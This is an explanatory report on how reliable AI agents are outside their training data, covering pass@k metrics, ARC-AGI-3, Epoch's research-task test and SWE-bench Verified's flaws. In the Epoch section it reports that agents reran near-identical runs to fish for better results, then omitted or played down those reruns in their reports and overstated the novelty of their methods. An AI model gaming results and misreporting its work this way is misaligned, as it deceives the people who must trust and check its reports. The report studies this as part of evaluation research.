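# How reliable AI agents are outside their training data, and how far benchmark scores carry over to real work

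## Agents, reliability and what counts as absent from training data

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a payment system. Companies use agents for work in software, customer service, office administration and finance. Researchers evaluate agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the best agents now score highly on many of them. A high score may not carry over to a real job, because the benchmark's tasks may resemble the model's training data much more closely than the job does. Most benchmarks also measure only how often an agent succeeds, not whether it would succeed again on the same task or how much damage it does when it fails.

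### How one request becomes a chain of steps

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To open a file or move money, it needs surrounding software, called a harness. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model's output names, and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Many harnesses also schedule checks and store notes for later steps.

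*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same point in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. With a worse search tool or a shorter memory, the same model may fail tasks that it would otherwise complete.

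*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer service, including airline bookings. When a customer wants to change a flight, the agent has to identify the customer, look up the reservation, read the airline's rules, search for other flights, get the customer's consent and update the airline's database. In one case the ticket is basic economy, which the rules do not allow anyone to change, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook instead. Each step relies on earlier ones, so an agent that misreads the fare class near the start can carry out every later step correctly and still leave the customer with the wrong result.

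An agent's final report may not match what it did. The agent may report that it booked a flight, but the outcome, as Anthropic uses the term, is whether a reservation exists in the database. If there is none, the report is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Models hallucinate partly because many tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Wang and colleagues use a narrower category, fabrication, for cases where an agent asserts a fact or result it never observed, as distinct from misreading something it did observe. An agent can also act on a hallucination, for example by making up an account number at one step and using it for a payment at the next.

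### Inside and outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training data covers and how often each occurs. For most models, requests in English make up far more of it than requests in Igbo. A task is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the task.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, put this formally. Let x be an input and y the right output. The distribution of the data factors into two parts:

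p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs turn up and how often, and the second describes which output is right for a given input. When both are the same in training and in testing, the test is in distribution. In a covariate shift only the inputs change, as when the airline's customers start writing in Hindi but want the same things. In a label shift the inputs stay the same and the right output changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The booking agent would face a label shift if a new airline rule meant that the same request called for a different action than it did last year. If the agent can read the new rule in its instructions, the problem becomes easier, because the input then contains the information needed to choose the right action. Hupkes and colleagues call it a full shift when both factors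 change at once.

Agents can encounter such shifts in more places than a model that only answers questions. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from robotics, where engineers have long dealt with machines that work in simulation but fail in the real world. The scheme covers differences in what the agent observes (typing errors, another language), the actions open to it (two tools with nearly the same name), how the environment responds (a tool that times out) and what counts as success (a correct answer that arrives too late or costs too much). *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list.

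*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that models train on so much of the web that the line between what is inside and outside their training data has blurred. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets around this by training a small model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, then giving it misspelled words. The researchers expected the stories to contain no typing errors, and because they had chosen all the training data, they could call the misspelled words out of distribution with some confidence.

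Nobody outside the company can check whether a problem was in a commercial model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require some public disclosure about training data, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but a list of sources would not show whether they contained a particular problem, perhaps reworded or translated. Most claims that a commercial agent has met something new rest on what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, where researchers assume the test data is new to the model without verifying it, sometimes because they have no access to the training data.

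The opposite worry is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally when people copy a published benchmark into discussions and code repositories, and a later web crawl collects the copies. A high score may then reflect memory. Some benchmarks include a canary, a distinctive string of characters that lets developers find the documents containing it and exclude them from training, but this works only if developers do the filtering. A task that is free of contamination is not necessarily novel. Nobody may ever have written down the sum 48,213 + 7,769, for example, but it is an ordinary addition problem.

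### What testers use in place of novelty

Since testers cannot inspect the training data, they design tests that make earlier exposure unlikely.

- **Tasks invented for the test:** the testers make up a game, a puzzle or a small software world that did not exist before.
- **Private tasks:** the testers keep the tasks and answers unpublished, so that a crawl of the web cannot collect them.
- **Events after the training cutoff:** the answer depends on something that happened after the model's training data ends.
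- **Altered versions of known tasks:** the testers reword a familiar task or change its figures, files or tools.

These substitutes become less useful over time. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate the fictional business software in *APIFlow-Bench*, so they can produce a new private set whenever they need one. They also publish the answer keys for the current set, and acknowledge that nothing then prevents a developer from training on them.

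The substitutes also produce different kinds of novelty, and a failure means something different for each. Sometimes only the answer is new. Suppose an agent has to find a company's revenue for a quarter that ended after the agent's training cutoff. The agent cannot recall the figure, but the method (find the filing, read the right line of the table) is familiar, and a wrong answer points to poor searching or guessing. Private tasks are often new only in this sense too, because an unpublished exam question can be much like many published ones.

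A new kind of task is harder to find. One example is a game with no instructions or published rules, where the agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) makes a related distinction for agents in training, between unseen tasks in an environment where the agent has already practised and environments whose states, actions and dynamics are new to it.

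A familiar task can also be new to an agent because its environment has changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a task as an instruction, an environment and a grader, and they change only the environment. For example, if an agent usually saves its work in a certain folder, the testers might make that folder read-only without telling it. The task is still solvable, since the agent can restore its permission to write there, but it has to find out why its usual routine failed. Singh and colleagues stress that the novelty depends on the agent's strategy, because a change that defeats one strategy may not affect another. A perturbation is often milder than this, such as a small change to a task's wording, tools or surroundings that should leave the correct result unchanged.

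### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do on a good attempt, while its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does so, and how bad its failures are. This broad definition of reliability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which takes it from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns it into twelve metrics. Predictability includes calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Other papers use the word "reliability" more narrowly. Wang and colleagues use it only for completing the task and call the broader concept "dependability", while *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) equates reliability with success on every repeat.

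Repeats matter because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can take a different path through the same task on another day. There are three common ways to score repeated attempts:

- **pass@1** is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt.
- **pass@k** is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k** is the share that it solves on every one of k attempts.

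*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual way of estimating pass@k. The measure suits programming, where someone can generate many candidate programs and use automatic tests to find one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request properly every time.

To estimate either, testers run each task n times, with n at least k, and count the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

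pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The testers then average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Two agents can have the same expected pass@1 but differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, agent A might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt, independent of its other attempts.

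| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | about 33% |

B's chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A and B tie on a leaderboard that ranks agents by pass@1.

These two agents are also the extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the inequality behind the example: pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. The two are equal only when the success rate is the same on every task, as it is for B. Pass^k also cannot exceed pass@1, so any agent with a pass@1 of 80% has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%, and finding the exact value takes repeated runs. Anthropic's guide calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time, which is right for an agent like B and too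 low for most others.

Which agent is more useful depends on the work. Someone who learns which tasks A cannot do can give those to a person and let A do the rest unsupervised. B's work can't be divided this way, because any of its results might be wrong. But B is much more useful where checking takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm, because a few retries will solve nearly every task.

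### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies within a single attempt. If a task needs N independent steps and the agent gets each right with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 69-step task just under half the time. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

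This arithmetic often overstates the risk, because it assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. Agents can notice and correct mistakes, for example when a command returns an error message, a program fails its test, or a search for a reservation finds nothing. If an agent catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it completes a twenty-step task about 90% of the time.

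Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect over a longer run with hypothetical numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent can't repair errors, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing permanently. If it has a 25% chance at each step of repairing an existing error, about six in ten do.

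The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because they cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of all tasks and 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but over 100 steps it completes about 57% of tasks, not the 37% that the simple formula gives. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord withdraws his earlier assumption that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task.

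The simple formula can also overestimate reliability. An unnoticed error may make later errors more likely, since the agent goes on reasoning from a false premise. Recovery helps only where the agent can undo what it did. If an agent sends a payment and receives no confirmation, trying again may pay twice, because the first payment may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost, or it may have failed.

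## Tasks made to be new: ARC-AGI-3 and an unseen research method

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions in machine reasoning, designed the games from scratch so that a model could not know them from its training data. In March 2026 the best commercial models scored below 1%, and in November one scored 100%. Results were much weaker in a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October. The group asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one that they had not seen, and neither came close.

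### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles used for official scores are private, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why keeping them private is no longer enough to make them new to a model. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The training data then includes puzzles close to the private ones, even if none of those has leaked. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours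 (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt gave neither the code nor the benchmark's name.

In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The player has to discover what the controls do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on ideas nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

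ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and split the rest into two private sets of 55, one for testing commercial models over the internet and one for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones gives little advantage.

One of the games is called s5i5, since a descriptive name might give away the goal. An agent starting it receives a grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions. In its first few turns, it might click on a coloured patch, compare the new grid with the old one, and find that a bar has grown longer. It might click again to see whether the bar grows by the same amount, then try another patch and find that it rotates something instead. After a dozen such tests, the agent would have a rough list of what each control does, but it would still have to guess what the bars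 are for, and it would get no confirmation of a correct guess until the level ended.

According to an ARC Prize post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept notes on this game. On the eighth level, it recorded the direction of a central hub and the length of each moving part in a private shorthand ("L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…"). It also matched each operation to the control that performs it. With a record like this, an agent can plan a whole sequence of moves before making any of them.

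### How the score counts actions

To set a standard, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. That is why the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, though this doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

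The score compares the number of actions that an agent takes with the number that a person took. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The baseline h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

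Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and three times as many on the third, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.11) / 15, or about 12%, although it finished three of the five levels. Low scores therefore need careful interpretation. The leading models of March 2026 scored below 1.7%, which is what an agent would score if it completed only the tutorial level of every five-level game, with twice as many actions as the human baseline.

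### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, ARC Prize tested models without tools, using a short prompt that told them they were playing a game and should try to win. Whatever a model wrote in its reply carried over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. ARC Prize now calls its minimal setup the standard harness, and since September it has also reported scores with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own memory features.

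ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in an entry dated 17 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score came with the adapter, citing the foundation's 4 December announcement of its yearly competition results. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

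| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models are still far behind on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. At least for these models, skill at the older benchmark hardly carried over to the newer one, as one would expect if training had covered the puzzles much more densely than the games.

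### What the adapter changes

OpenAI had described the underlying problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's simple games. OpenAI's researchers looked at the model's attempts and found two reasons for the low score, both in the harness.

First, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Models of this kind write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available. In the harness, Sol had its past moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

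The second was that the harness capped the history at 175,000 characters and deleted the oldest messages beyond that. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 frames fill the history, even without any notes. Human players needed about 50 actions for the sixth level of a game called vc33, so an agent playing equally well would have had the level's first frames deleted from its history before finishing.

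OpenAI changed both settings. Retained reasoning keeps the chain of thought in the model's input from one turn to the next, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the start. With these changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text as before. It also completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

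ARC Prize's provider adapter does the same two things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less, because an agent that remembers the rules needs fewer turns and less text.

### The dispute over which score counts

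ARC Prize originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, because a harness can contain its designer's solution and the benchmark would then measure the designer's intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

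OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers get. Retained reasoning and compaction are part of ChatGPT and of its programming agent Codex, and neither contains anything specific to the games. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every user. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

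The adapter score seems the better guide to what an agent can do in practice, because people who deploy an agent will normally leave its memory on. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but those conditions penalise a model more if its developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning.

Scores in the two columns are not comparable because they come from different harnesses. Press coverage of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW later acknowledged that it had done so too. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. OpenAI presented Astra's higher score as a sign that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun, while ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

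### What the earlier failures measured

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper took the models' scores of below 1% as evidence about the models themselves. It argued that they reason well only in fields that their training has covered and where answers can be checked exactly. Highly efficient adaptation to something new was, in the paper's words, "still well outside our reach".

That conclusion was too strong, because part of the failure came from the test setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues changed only the process around the models. In their harness, the agent writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan its moves. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 95% on the public games with this harness, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had scored 99%. These figures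 are somewhat inflated, because the public set is easier and the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, no number of reruns would have produced these scores if the models could not perceive the grids or infer a rule.

The models also improved, so better memory can't account for the whole rise. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder private games with the standard harness, well above the 38.3% that Sol reached on the public games with both memory settings on.

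Outsiders can't rule out a less flattering explanation, that a developer generated thousands of similar games and trained on them. The games' format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and the foundation suspects the same thing happened with the earlier puzzles. The private games would still be new in their details, but playing an unexplained game on a 64 by 64 grid would be a familiar kind of task. The November scores would then be weaker evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar situations than the same scores would have been in March.

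The competition entries are some evidence that agents can score highly without targeted training. They have to run without internet access on limited hardware, and the winner reached 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on one graphics card. Its agents test a guess with a few actions at a time, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain when the model's context is cleared. None of its training used the test games. But the system was built for this benchmark, and Frieder attributes its score to many design and training choices combined, none of them decisive alone.

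A score of 99.9% leaves little room for inconsistency on these 55 games, and with the adapter Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting mentioned above or listed from medium upward in ARC Prize's table. How far the skill extends beyond games is a separate question. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected problems with open-ended real tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives this some support. It found that neither model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's tests on its own office work.

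### A training method the models had not seen

For its test InnovationEval, Epoch AI took a successful idea from a recent machine learning paper that the models had never seen, and gave the models the problem that the idea addresses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

The idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Developers often improve a language model by having it attempt programming or mathematics tasks and rewarding correct answers. Each attempt usually yields a single number, which shows whether it succeeded but not where it went wrong. The test environment often produces more detail, such as an error message naming the line that failed, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this text for training. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and training then moves the original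 model towards the choices it would have made with that feedback. The model acts as its own teacher, so each attempt provides information about many individual words rather than a single score for the whole attempt.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then measured how much of SDPO's gain over the existing method they achieved.

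Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task's scope. With those tricks excluded and training time held equal, 15% remained, and the method seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which is no real improvement, according to the full report, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026).

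Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When their ideas failed to help, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones, which raises the score without improving the method. If a method's results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both agents recognised this problem in their own records. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out of its report. Both agents also described their methods at length as new and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

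Someone who read only the reports would have believed that both projects succeeded. This is arguably worse than the low scores, because a person then has to check every result, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Knowledge of the method or general ability

Two newer models came out before Epoch finished its report, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, but neither model matched the original paper's results. Astra partly rebuilt SDPO without naming it, and at one point searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method, but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

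The newer models are both more capable and better informed, so their scores alone can't separate the two explanations. The record of Astra's work shows that its method descends from SDPO, and Owen and Bye conclude that memorisation was the main reason for its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which added knowledge without changing the model's ability, and Fable 5 still fell short of the published result. So knowledge probably explains most of Astra's lead over Sol, but it isn't enough to complete the task. The agents also struggled to make a known idea work. It is still unknown whether Astra could have found a comparable method unaided. Testing that would require a newer paper that Astra has not seen.

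The test also has limits in the other direction. It covers one method and a handful of models. SDPO was chosen because it had worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method don't produce anything as good. A fairer comparison would be with a group of researchers who had the same starting point and computing budget, and many of them might also have achieved 15% or less.

Models do better on research tasks with a quick and precise measure of success. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training. The testers ran each solution 200 times so that a lucky run could not be mistaken for an improvement.

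This suggests that feedback matters at least as much as novelty. ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar, but they respond immediately and consistently to every action and show clearly when a level is complete. The models know a lot about machine learning, but experiments in Epoch's test could take hours, and their results depended partly on chance. Of the two conditions in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the need for an exact check has more support than the need for knowledge of the field.

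### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics has the most exact checks of any field, and in 2026 it supplied the clearest evidence that models can produce answers absent from their training data. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Nobody had these proofs before, so no model can have memorised them. The proofs may still combine known methods in a new way, since the models' training data contains a great deal of mathematics.

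A proof shows that a model can solve a problem but gives little information about how often it does. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts. Where a computer can check every proof, failed attempts only use up computing time, so pass@k is a suitable measure. Models' successes also get much more publicity than their failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate.

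Keeping the best of many attempts gives a bad result when the check is unreliable. A mathematician who keeps the one proof in 500 that passes a computer's check has a correct proof. Sol and Fable 5 kept the best of many training runs, but their check was unreliable, so the result they kept was mostly due to luck.

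## SWE-bench Verified and whether passing code would be accepted

Programmers check most code by running tests, which are less exact than a computer's check of a proof because a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to grade agents on 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, and for about a year and a half it was a standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because models had seen some of the tasks in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A month later METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a study which found that the people who run the projects would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

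### From issue to grade

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", someone else proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. The original SWE-bench (2023) collected issues that 12 Python projects had resolved this way.

Each task has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail until the issue is fixed. Those in the second, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, and show whether a change has broken something else. The agent gets the issue text and the project's files as they were before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if every test passes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created the Verified version in 2024 by having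 software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and keeping 500.

The task django-11451 comes from an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function queries the database even when it has no username to look up. An agent would search the project for this function and find that it starts with the username it was given. If there is none, it looks for one under another name, since some sites have people log in with an email address. Then it looks up the user in the database. The human fix adds two lines before the database lookup to stop the function if the username or password is still missing.

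Suppose the agent submits the same two lines. Hidden tests determine whether it passes or fails, and nobody reads its code. One test might call the function without a username and count the database queries. This test would fail on the old code and pass on the new. If the agent had put its lines one step earlier, the test would still pass, but users could no longer log in with an email address, and a regression test for email logins would fail.

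### What OpenAI's audit found

In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the issue doesn't specify. One task is to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the task doesn't describe. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the task describes only one of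 them, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best agents were already close to the highest score they could reach without luck or inside knowledge.

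Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 rounds each. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix with its line numbers when given only the task's identifier.

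This shows that the models can recall some answers when questioned, but not how often they do so in an ordinary run. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds. Recall can also be imperfect. GPT-5.2's answer for django-11451, which OpenAI presents as the exact fix, contains the correct two lines but puts them before the search for another username, where they would lock out everyone who logs in by email. An agent working on the actual files might notice this mistake.

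Overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel out. Contamination helps most on the tasks with overly strict tests, because an agent trained on the original change can reproduce the name or setting that the tests require. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks can only be solved this way. Agent A solves 90% of the 420 fair tasks and none of the others, for a score of 75.6%. Agent B solves only 85% of the fair tasks but reproduces memorized answers to half of the other 80, so it scores 79.4% and ranks above A despite being worse at programming.

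OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have the same faults as tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. This raises scores even when the model has never seen the task. Human reviewers reported inadequate test coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review reported it in 4.1%.

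### What maintainers would have merged

METR tested whether maintainers, the people responsible for a project, would accept code that passes the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 tasks. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). The maintainers worked on GitHub much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

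The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reported the agents' results relative to this baseline, so an agent gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. The agents' adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

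The baseline comes from 47 reviews, so the true approval rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 55%, the agents' adjusted scores would be about a quarter higher. The broad finding also holds under a looser standard. METR asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable, and when it counted every change at least 80% of the way there as a success, the agents' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

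The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was poorly written (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions), broke other code, or didn't properly fix the issue. Tests are meant to catch the last two problems, but these changes had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of its additional passing changes for their quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

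METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

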